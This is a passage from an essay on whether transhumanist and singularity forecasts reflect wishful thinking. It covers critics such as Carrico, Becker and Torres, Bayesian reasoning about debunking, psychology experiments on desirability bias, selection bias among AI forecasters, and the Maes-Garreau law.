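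Religious writers have noticed the likeness too. First Things published *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* in 2011, the day before some Christians expected the Second Coming. The article points out that believers expect both events at a specific moment and that both beliefs rest on faith. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares the two at greater length in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, which discusses popular evangelical authors such as Hal Lindsey. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, Cole-Turner finds that evangelicals and transhumanists both think the great transformation has already begun, but disagree about how far people can control it.

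A movement can resemble a religion and still make correct forecasts, and Tirosh-Samuelson mostly doesn't try to show that transhumanism's forecasts are false. She uses the phrase "wishful thinking" for a much narrower claim, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge's prediction that transhumanism will become the religion of a galactic civilisation. Some transhumanists are happy with the comparison with religion. Gregory Jordan urged his fellow transhumanists to define transhumanism as a religion, and Julian Huxley published *Religion Without Revelation* thirty years before he proposed the word "transhumanism".

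### Aims that are not goals

Michael Anissimov wrote that he openly embraced "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" as goals. Dale Carrico, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, replied on his blog, Amor Mundi, that these are not goals, because a goal affects what somebody does next. In his view, announcing that people will live for thousands of years affects only who belongs to the group, and transhumanists say it for the pleasure of belonging. He called their big dreams "infantile wish-fulfillment fantasies".

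Carrico also presents transhumanists with a dilemma. If they only want better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everybody agrees with them and nobody needs a movement. If they want something else, they can't claim the credibility of the scientists working on those things.

But there is plenty of room between the two. Most medical research deals with one disease at a time. Someone who wanted to slow ageing itself would fund different experiments, and those experiments could fail. That is an ordinary goal, though a very ambitious one. Carrico's claim has become least accurate about superintelligence. He could once dismiss the people pursuing it as marginal figures without serious grant money, but Altman and Amodei now run large companies that are trying to build it.

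His point about belonging is more useful. If people repeat a forecast to show that they belong to a group, they would repeat it whether or not it was right. The forecast may still be right, but outsiders should give much less weight to how many members believe it.

### A flattering story for the rich

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science journalist, accuses billionaires of wishful thinking in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he said that these men hold "almost a religious faith", which convinces them that whatever makes them richer is also good for humanity. He said this faith gives them a sense of meaning and "moral absolution", and that they think they needn't worry about legal or physical limits, or even about death.

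Money, as well as the fear of death, can be a motive for these forecasts. The head of an AI company gains financially when investors believe AI will transform the world, whether or not it does.

Becker also says, according to Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), that the billionaires have little or no expertise in engineering or astrophysics. That may be a good reason to ignore what some of them say about Mars. It is a weaker reason to dismiss Amodei, a former biology researcher, or the thousands of AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey.

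Torres (2026) makes the newest version of the charge in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*. In a video Torres quotes, Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Torres calls this a marketing strategy, and argues that Amodei really aims to replace the human condition with a posthuman one but talks about cures because they sound less alarming. As evidence, Torres cites a passage on "biological freedom" in Amodei's 2024 essay, where Amodei looks forward to people controlling their own weight, appearance and reproduction. Extropians used to call something similar "morphological freedom".

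The similarity is real, but Amodei published the passage in an essay anyone can read, so he is not hiding it. Whether AI can cure cancer also doesn't depend on what he would like to do afterwards.

Another quotation in the same article is more of a problem for him. In a second video, Amodei says the cures might take five, ten or fifteen years, admits he doesn't know exactly, and insists he really believes it can be done. He may be sincere, but the chief executive of an AI company would probably say this whether or not the cures were coming.

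### Criticism from inside the movement

Supporters of transhumanism made some of the same complaints. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) defends human enhancement while rejecting the optimism that usually goes with it. Another transhumanist, Simon Young, had told Verdoux that a pessimistic transhumanist was "a contradiction in terms", and Verdoux tries to prove him wrong in the paper.

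Verdoux thinks transhumanists see steady progress in the history of technology because they count the problems that technology has solved and forget the ones it created. Kurzweil, for example, has discussed tiny police robots that would protect the world from "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves and eat everything. People would no doubt celebrate the robots as a triumph, though the robots would only make them about as safe as they are today, when there is no grey goo. Kurzweil also compares modern life with life a few centuries ago. Verdoux cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who argued that townspeople in Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the sickest and shortest-lived people in history, so modern life looks especially good next to theirs.

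Verdoux is also pessimistic about the future. Before 1945, only one or two kinds of event might have wiped out humanity, mainly asteroids and comets. Bostrom has since listed 23 kinds of existential risk, most of them products of technology, so Verdoux calculates that the number will have grown 12- to 23-fold in the century to 2045. This increase is weak evidence, because twenty very remote dangers can pose less total risk than one serious danger, and four of Bostrom's 23 are catch-alls for something unforeseen. Verdoux supports the argument with other authors' estimates of the chance of disaster, but concedes that scholars who expect the worst may be more likely to write books about it.

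Verdoux still concludes that people should pursue enhancement, because banning dangerous technologies would drive them underground and people with better minds might manage the dangers better. Verdoux calls this position "rational capitulationism" and can hardly have reached it by assuming that everything will turn out well. So the charge of wishful thinking doesn't fit every transhumanist, though Verdoux thought the utopians strongly predominated.

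Anissimov changed his tone within a year. Early in 2010, The New Atlantis reported, he declared that "transhumanism has already won". His evidence was that billions of people would love to upgrade their bodies and stay young. That shows the wish is common, but not that anything will satisfy it.

By October he was media director of the Singularity Institute and had lost patience with people who were waiting for technology to solve all their problems. Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* reports that he told them to exercise, go for a hike, and sign up for cryonics if they wanted to. He thought that until somebody could build machines able to work on the body molecule by molecule, it was unrealistic to rely on technology almost worshipfully. He was criticising how people behaved while they waited, and he still believed the forecast.

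Others in the movement doubted forecasting itself. In the post *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which transhumanists founded, welcomes its readers' scepticism about the "fantastic possibilities" that some of the more vocal transhumanists promote.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the idea of a ring-shaped benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists later confirmed by other means that the molecule is a ring. Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, makes the same point against Horgan, arguing that things people want to be true sometimes turn out to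 be true.

However, the origin of a belief can matter in another way. Suppose a hiker checks a compass and then notices a magnet beside it. The needle may happen to point north, but it would have pointed the same way wherever north was, so the hiker has learned nothing from it. A debunking argument applies this reasoning to beliefs. If whatever caused a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, then somebody's holding it is no evidence for it.

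Few causes are quite as bad as the magnet, so it helps to use numbers. The following are invented. Before hearing from any advocate, a listener gives a probability of 0.30 to the forecast that ageing will end this century. An advocate then makes that forecast. If the forecast is right, the chance that this advocate would make it is 0.9. If it is wrong, the advocate badly wants it to be right and would make it anyway with a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's new probability is

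(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

A more careful advocate might have only a 0.2 probability of making the forecast if it were wrong. After hearing the forecast from this advocate, the listener should give it a probability of 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

| Chance of making the forecast if it is right | Chance of making it if it is wrong | Listener moves from 0.30 to |
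|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

So the charge of wishful thinking can matter a great deal. A listener who trusted the advocate and reached a probability of 0.66 should drop to about 0.33 after learning how strongly the advocate wished for the outcome. But even if the advocate would have made the same forecast whether it was right or wrong, the listener's probability would still be 0.30. To lower it further, a critic would have to show that advocates are more likely to make the forecast when it is wrong than when it is right, which nobody seems to have argued, or give a separate reason to doubt the forecast.

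But the 0.30 has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the listener would have said 0.10 before reading anything, and one trusted advocate who appeared careful seemed to justify raising it to 0.33. If that advocate turns out to be wishful, the figure should drop to 0.11. People who got their whole picture of the future from Kurzweil's books may have to lower their estimates more than they expect.

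How much the number of believers supports a forecast also depends on whether they reached their views independently. Ten wishful advocates who did so would together raise a probability of 0.30 to about 0.58, but if nine of them got the idea from the tenth, those nine would add almost nothing.

A wishful advocate who refuses to make the forecast tells a listener more. On the same figures, a refusal has a probability of 0.1 if the forecast is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, and it lowers the listener from 0.30 to 0.18. If Anissimov had dropped the forecast in 2010, that would have been worth more than another post from Carrico. Horgan deserves some credit on this score too, since he says he would love to believe. (He has also spent much of his career as a sceptic, which is an interest of its own.)

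A critic therefore has to show that the second number in the table is high, and pointing out a wish isn't enough to show that. Yudkowsky, for example, wants what Kurzweil wants but expects AI to kill everyone. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, quotes him hoping for "[p]erfect health, immortality". Measuring how much a wish usually changes a forecast requires experiments, which also have to account for any motives pessimists may have.

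One way to avoid the problem is to ask people who have not taken sides. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue that carried Horgan's article, says the editors looked mostly for contributors who were not on record as accepting or rejecting "singularity dogma". The title and the word "dogma" suggest that the editors themselves were less neutral.

The charge of wishful thinking bears on whether to take an advocate's word for something. When an advocate gives an argument, a listener can check it, and the advocate's hopes make no difference to whether it is sound. They do affect which arguments the listener hears. A lawyer, for example, can defend a client without saying anything false, by leaving things out. Verdoux makes this kind of complaint about histories of progress, and the remedy is to look for what is missing.

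### The replies, and where they fall short

The simplest reply to the comparison with religion is that it provides no evidence about engineering. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the idea partly because it sounded so much like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and this evidence eventually persuaded most of those scientists.

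The features these forecasts share with religion are also very common. The doctors who eradicated smallpox wanted to end an ancient evil for good and thought the future would be better than the past. The comparison can't distinguish a hopeful forecast from a gloomy one either, because religions prophesy both salvation and destruction.

This reply is correct about machines, but it doesn't address what the comparison implies about believers. In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, Becker traces the singularity back through science fiction to Christian movements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which hoped to use technology to reach heaven. If people found the story attractive before computers existed, its appeal can't come entirely from evidence about computers, which is a reason to raise the second number in the table.

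Messerly also argues in defence that religious immortality rests on yearning alone, while technological immortality rests on scientific possibilities. But calling something possible is a much weaker claim than forecasting it, and Messerly himself grants that the singularity is "for the moment science fiction". He also dismisses religious belief as mere yearning, although many believers offer arguments for it, and this is very close to what he objects to in Horgan.

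Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers Torres, who coined the acronym with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here, the community Yudkowsky founded), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters enormously). Torres has called the bundle "a new, secular religion" that atheists invented because their lives lacked meaning. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. Torres also writes as if anyone who accepts one of these views accepts the rest, but many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

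Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, such as how likely advanced AI is this century and how dangerous it would be. That seems right, but Brennan doesn't defend any answer in the essay. Brennan also helps the critics by observing that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything, share assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often don't notice they are making. One is that the future will get very strange very quickly. If Brennan is right, their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who started from different assumptions.

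In *The penalty of Adams*, the angriest reply to Becker, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses him of contradicting himself. According to Ćirković, Becker treats superintelligence as an impossible fantasy but also wants heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. Ćirković objects that an impossible danger needs no precautions. He finds the same contradiction in Becker's claims that people will never settle space and that attempts to do so would waste resources.

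Neither pair of claims is contradictory. A government could reasonably stop someone from spending billions on a perpetual motion machine, because the machine could never work and the money would be wasted. Becker told Hendrix that the race to build AI already uses a lot of energy, much of it from coal and other dirty sources. He also argues that even if Altman were right and superintelligence arrived within four years, it wouldn't solve climate change, because what is missing is mostly political will. A person can make that argument without believing that superintelligence is possible.

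Ćirković then explains Becker's views by their origin, which is what he accuses Becker of doing. He attributes them to radical socialism, and points out that Becker, who writes about billionaires and their "kept futurists", took a grant from a billionaire's foundation. If Ćirković is right about Becker's politics, Becker might reject the forecast with a probability of 0.9 if it were wrong and 0.8 if it were right. His rejection would then lower our listener's probability that the forecast is right only from 0.30 to 0.28, but his politics would not make his arguments any better or worse.

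### Arguments that don't depend on motives

At least one of Becker's arguments does not depend on billionaires' motives. Energy use that grows by 3% a year grows about 19-fold in a century and about seven-trillion-fold in a thousand years. He told Hendrix that people would need all the energy on Earth within a couple of centuries, the Sun's whole output about a thousand years later, and that of the observable universe a few thousand years after that. His dates are rough, but growth at that rate has to stop. This refutes forecasts of endless growth but not forecasts of an end to ageing, since a person who stays healthy for 500 years need not use more energy each year than one who dies at 80.

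Horgan's best argument is about the brain. Kurzweil had claimed that reverse-engineering the brain would be manageable because its design is contained in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied in *Singularity Schtick* that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. Horgan's reply is stronger, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome does nothing without a living cell. This weakens the forecast of uploading. It matters less for superintelligence, because engineers have built today's AI systems without copying a brain.

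Horgan goes too far when he says that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. In 2011 doctors began to use drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, which free the immune system to attack tumours, and some people with advanced melanoma have lived for many years as a result. But this is one kind of treatment that works for some patients, and it is far from ending cancer.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes of "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", much as Carrico does, but also doubts that technology companies would share their gains from a singularity with everyone else. This doubt concerns the fourth of the five steps, whether those in power would share the technologies, and does not depend on anyone having fantasies. The history of HIV drugs gives some support to both sides. The drugs cost around $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, and programmes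 in poor countries now pay less than $100. But the price fell only after generic manufacturers and campaigners fought to lower it, and millions of people died in the meantime.

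## How can a wish change a forecast?

An advocate's hopes count against a forecast only if people with such hopes tend to make that forecast even when it is wrong. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how wishes affect expectations. They have found an effect, but it is less reliable than most people assume, and it depends a good deal on what people are asked and how clear the evidence is.

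### Finding reasons for what one wants

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that wishes affect beliefs through ordinary reasoning. People who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept it only if they succeed, so they can't simply believe what they like. The wish affects which memories they search, which rules they apply and how hard they look for flaws. They don't notice this influence, and because they have found reasons, they feel objective.

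In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference. The men presumably had the same general beliefs about caffeine as the women, so the women's doubts probably came from the threat to their own health. When the article described the risk as minor, the difference among women disappeared.

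In a later experiment on how people reach such doubts, participants read a detailed account of a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the result rated the study's methods as less sound and listed fewer strengths in them. But they could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones, so their bias stayed within the limits of what was plausible.

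If Kunda is right, a wish can change a forecast much more when the evidence is thin than when it is clear, and almost all evidence about life after a singularity is thin.

### Are people too optimistic about their own lives?

Many popular books say that people are optimists by nature, and the research behind this claim mostly goes back to one design. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. They can't all have better chances than average, so this looked like a bias. In a second study, reading other students' reasons for expecting good things reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

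Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Later studies usually asked people to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose that everyone knows their own future perfectly. The 6% who will get the disease answer +3, and the 94% who won't answer −1, for "a little less likely than average". The mean answer is

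0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

A researcher would read this negative figure as optimism, even though everybody answered correctly. The unlucky 6% would have to answer about +16 to balance the others, but the scale stops at +3.

Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for such problems and found no remaining optimism. The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people won't experience those either. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, found undue pessimism about rare desirable events, which they attributed to people thinking about their own chances and forgetting that everyone else's are low too. Living to 150 would be a rare desirable event, so a critic of transhumanism can't just point to a general human optimism.

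### What happens when researchers control the wish

A better test is to give people a reason to want an outcome and check whether they then expect it more, which a survey can't do. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected the same of him. But some voters may have preferred a candidate because he seemed likely to win, and others may have heard mostly good things about one man, which would affect both their preference and their forecast.

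Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed only experiments in which researchers had varied how desirable an outcome was, and found just 17 reports. Most used a design from a 1951 study in which children drew from packs containing a known share of picture cards. A picture card sometimes won a point and sometimes lost one. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children said they expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect. In a 1953 version, undergraduates expected the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

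The combined results depend heavily on the question:

| What people judged | What they gave | Participants | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 841 | Odds 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A likelihood or level of confidence | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and similar events | A likelihood | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

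The first result means that if half of a group would predict an event they didn't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it. The second result is effectively zero. The third is small. A typical person who wanted the outcome would give it a higher likelihood than would about 58% of those who didn't.

Results vary widely around that small average. In two experiments with dart-throwing teams, each side rated its own player's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side did. In a trivia contest, participants were too confident that their teammate would win on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, so wanting to win did not make them more hopeful overall.

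Card games are an unusual test because the researcher tells people the odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, used real contests instead. They showed 269 students a video of a women's basketball game, assigned each student a team by tossing a coin, and promised a candy bar if that team won. They stopped the video with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. Among students asked to predict the winner, 75.4% chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

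Both questions offered only two options and should get the same answer. Park and colleagues think that people treat a request for a prediction as partly a request for a hunch, so they let their wishes influence it more. Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, had already suggested that people often judge the odds realistically but guess in the direction they want. Asking about likelihood reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Park and colleagues repeated the test with an endurance race, 82.4% predicted that their own athlete would win, and 67.6% said he was more likely to win.

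So bold statements such as "we will defeat ageing" deserve more suspicion than percentages in a survey. The experiments may also understate the bias in forecasts about a singularity. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people have a reason to be careful when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. A student with a candy bar at stake finds out in minutes, but someone who forecasts the world of 2100 will probably never find out, and no experiment has run long enough to test such a forecast.

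### Fear may matter more than hope

In most of these studies, people could win something, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a threat in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Their five experiments had 1,714 participants in all. In the first, people had to say whether a pattern on a screen tilted left or right, and one of the two directions carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers had no effect on the shock and they earned money for being right, so they had good reason to report what they saw. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

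People were worse at recognising the patterns they had reason to fear. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) found that participants correctly identified an average of 78.0% of the harmless patterns but 69.7% of the threatening ones across the first four experiments. Guessing would have given 50%. The gap was about 4 points with shocks and 17 with losses in the second experiment, and it grew when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

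Raising the reward for a correct answer, in some cases 200-fold, helped only in a task where people could improve their answers by counting dots, and then only those who did more counting. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the same kind of outcome to some people as a loss and to others as a gain. Those who faced a loss showed wishful thinking, while those who faced a gain underestimated the chance of the good outcome.

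This is the best experimental support for the critics' claim that fear of death drives transhumanist forecasts. Death is a feared loss, the evidence about escaping it is ambiguous, and more effort can't do much to clarify that evidence. But misreading a pattern that appears briefly on a screen is very different from defending a forecast for decades against people who disagree. The fifth experiment also suggests that people who see a longer life as a bonus might underrate its chances, while those who see it as a rescue from death might overrate them.

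Experience doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Massey and colleagues (2011) found that American football fans were as optimistic about their teams after four months of making predictions as after four weeks. Some other results in this field have not been replicated. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, reported that people overestimate the chances of both good and bad outcomes compared with neutral ones, but de Molière and Harris could not reproduce the effect in 2016.

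### Where a wish can enter

A forecast about life after a singularity involves many small judgements, and a wish can influence each one without making any of them absurd.

One of them is the choice of date. Suppose that someone, after careful thought, gives the end of ageing a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, a 50% chance by 2090 and a 90% chance by 2200. If a journalist asks when it will happen, this person can answer "perhaps by 2045" without naming a year they consider impossible. Amodei's two video statements about cures, one allowing up to fifteen years and the other less than ten, show how easily the later dates drop out. (Researchers have also tested whether people pick dates that fall within their own lifetimes.)

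The forecaster also has to choose which outcome to predict. Suppose they give a transhumanist outcome 0.30 and divide the rest among four others so that none gets more than 0.25. The transhumanist outcome is the most likely of the five, so predicting it may feel natural, although there is a 0.70 chance that something else happens. Experts do this too. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum geologists and other industry experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%.

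People who think an outcome is both desirable and possible may start to expect it. Transhumanists have good arguments that no law of physics forbids a much longer life, but the same is true of lasting world peace, and being possible does not make either one likely. The shift from "possible" to "expected" is easy to miss because people seem to accept a welcome idea when the evidence merely allows it, though they usually want proof of an unwelcome one.

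However, wanting something can be a fair reason to think it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so has a better chance. Similarly, if millions of people want to stop ageing, some of them will pay for the research. A forecaster can reasonably count the money and the scientists, but it is a mistake to then raise the estimate further because the wish is strong.

Uneven checking can bias a forecast even when every criticism is correct. Suppose ten studies suggest a drug slows ageing and ten suggest it doesn't, and five in each group have serious flaws. A hopeful reader examines the unwelcome studies closely and finds four of the five flawed ones, but skims the welcome studies and finds only one. That leaves nine studies in favour and six against. Checking both groups closely would have left five of each. The reader can defend every rejection and won't feel biased.

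Finally, people who imagine a cure tend to imagine already having it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but doctors could not get it in large quantities until the 1940s, after other people had purified it, tested it and learned to make it in bulk. A superintelligence might do all this much faster, but the steps would still exist, and anyone whose forecast goes straight from discovery to use is assuming that each step is certain to succeed and takes no time.

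### How small biases add up

Because a transhumanist outcome needs several things to go right, small biases can have a large combined effect. Suppose it takes four steps, each with a probability of 0.7 if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. Someone who overestimates each probability by 0.1 gets 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

| Probability given to each of four steps | Probability of all four |
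|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 |

A hopeful person at the bottom of the table and a gloomy one at the top differ by at most 0.2 in the probability they give any step, and each might find the other's individual numbers quite reasonable. Yet the hopeful person thinks the outcome is three times as likely as the gloomy one does.

A wish shifts the estimate for every step in the same direction. Ordinary mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out. If a forecaster estimates the probabilities of two steps 0.1 too high and the other two 0.1 too low, the product is 0.23, almost the same as the correct 0.24.

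Judging by most of the experiments, people who state probabilities would err by less than 0.1 at each step. In the dart experiments the two sides differed by 0.10 at most, so each was perhaps 0.05 from a neutral view. An error of 0.05 at every step still raises the final probability from 0.24 to 0.32. And a forecaster who never writes the steps down doesn't get the benefit of thinking about probabilities.

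### Biased groups of unbiased people

A group's forecasts can lean one way even if no member is thinking wishfully. Suppose a thousand students make honest but widely varying guesses about when machines will match human intelligence. Those who think it will take twenty years are more likely to choose a career in AI than those who think it will take two hundred. A survey of the students who became AI researchers will then find earlier dates than a survey of all thousand would.

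AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in the MIRI dataset, an older collection of predictions. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than either group, and everyone else gave later dates than the other AI researchers, though the samples of futurists and everyone else were small. The two groups of AI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions recorded since 2000.

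AI Impacts thinks selection probably explains part of the gap, but accepts that expertise could explain it too. People who work on general intelligence may know things about it that other researchers don't. The collection can't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same gap. Events since then give some support to the expertise explanation, because the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

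The two decades concern when human-level AI will arrive. Selection could also affect views on whether it will be good for people, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it. AI companies' staff would then be more hopeful than equally well-informed people elsewhere, except perhaps on safety teams.

Publication also filters which forecasts readers see. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others have no reason to, so a reader who collects predictions from the ten books will find only the early ones. People who expect AI soon are also more worried or excited about it, and publishers prefer alarming books to reassuring ones.

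Careless record-keeping can have a similar effect. People in one group could apparently answer that AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The MIRI dataset originally listed the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other two. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people don't need a striking opinion to take part. It estimates very roughly that publication brings the median date forward by less than a decade.

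Commercial interest can influence both what people say and what they believe. A founder who tells investors that a product will transform medicine in five years will probably raise more money than one who says forty. Investors may therefore fill the industry with people who sincerely expect it to take five. Some founders may also come to believe their own pitch. Engelmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people deceived themselves because they wanted to be persuasive. Krizan and Windschitl note that even professional investment managers tend to expect what they prefer, although this correlation has the same weakness as the one among voters.

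### Gloom and scepticism can be biased too

Pessimists often assume that they are not fooling themselves. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, that depressed people see the world more accurately. *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis of that research, found that depressed people also had a positive bias, though a smaller one (0.14 standard deviations, against 0.29 for everyone else). They were therefore a little more realistic on average, but this doesn't support treating gloom as a sign of accuracy.

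People can become too pessimistic in several ways. Some expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed. In the experiments with shocks and losses, people with this habit showed less wishful thinking. Others think that too much optimism is more dangerous than too much pessimism. A person who warns of a disaster that never comes has wasted some money and effort, whereas one who fails to warn of a real disaster may have contributed to everyone's death. This difference is a very good reason to take precautions against an unlikely event, but it is easy to mistake it for a reason to call the event likely. Harris and colleagues found in two of their studies that people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

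Predictions of doom can also be appealing. Someone who believes that the next ten years will decide the fate of humanity has important work to do and a reason to be heard. Organisations that study catastrophe depend on donors who expect one. A company that warns that its own product might become dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. These motives don't show that the warnings are false, just as the fear of death doesn't show that hopes for longer life are false.

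Expecting little to change can also be comforting. A radiologist twenty years from retirement has much the same reason to find fault with a study of medical AI as Kunda's heavy caffeine users had to find fault with the article. Someone who has slowly come to terms with dying may not want to hear that their grandchildren might not have to die. Scientists also have a social reason to be cautious, because predicting a revolution that never arrives makes them look more foolish than failing to predict one that many others also missed.

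Scepticism that comes from needing the world to stay the same is hard to distinguish from good judgement, because most predictions of radical change fail and a careful forecaster starts from that record. New evidence should reveal the difference. A careful sceptic who was surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad should now expect faster progress, while one who needs the world to stay the same will decide that the Olympiad was never a good test.

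### Some practical checks

The most direct check for wishful thinking is to reverse the wish. Someone who thinks that AI will probably end ageing by 2060 could imagine the same technical evidence pointing to something dreadful, such as a treatment that only dictators could use. If the evidence would then look weak to them, it is also too weak to support their original forecast. Someone who expects extinction can ask whether an equally long chain of reasoning would convince them that everything will be fine.

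Some evidence suggests that this works. Kunda mentions a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which telling people to be accurate did not remove their bias. Asking people whether they would have judged the research the same way if it had supported the opposite conclusion worked much better.

It also helps to ask for probabilities instead of predictions, and for a range of years instead of a date. Someone asked when we will cure ageing may answer with a hunch. If they are asked for the years in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, it is harder for them to give only the early end of the range. For a forecast with several steps, the forecaster can write down a probability for each step before multiplying them. The forecaster may still be biased, but others can see which probability they disagree with.

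Kunda reports that people reasoned more carefully if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement to others, but not if they learned it afterwards. So a forecaster waiting for the results of an anti-ageing drug trial should decide beforehand what result would lower the forecast, and tell someone who hopes for the opposite of what the forecaster wants. A prize for accuracy is less promising, because larger rewards reduced wishful thinking only where people could use the extra effort to get better information.

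## Do people predict a singularity just in time to save themselves?

The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict the technologies they hope for will arrive just within their own expected lifetimes. If it held, a forty-year-old who wanted to be uploaded would expect uploading in about forty years, while a seventy-year-old with the same evidence would expect it in about ten. The law gives people a way to check the charge of wishful thinking without knowing a forecaster's motives, because many forecasts name a year and the forecaster's age is often on record.

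### A talk in Linz

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former supervisor, was there and described it about a decade later in his book *Flesh and Machines*. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), Brooks says that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they predicted alongside the years when they would turn seventy. He says the two matched for each of them, so they would all be saved "just in the nick of time".

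Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists a different text by her, "Building Artificial Creatures", alongside other people's articles about ageing and long life. So nobody can now check how many people were on her plot, how she chose them or how close the matches were. If there were only four, all born around 1950, and all had picked up the same popular guess of 2020, their matches would be a single coincidence and not four independent ones.

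Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, named the law in 2007. He named it partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had suggested that people place many kinds of plausible technology within their own lifespans. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly explains why Maes's colleagues cared about the date of the singularity. They thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to invent uploading straight away, so anyone who lived to see it would be safe.

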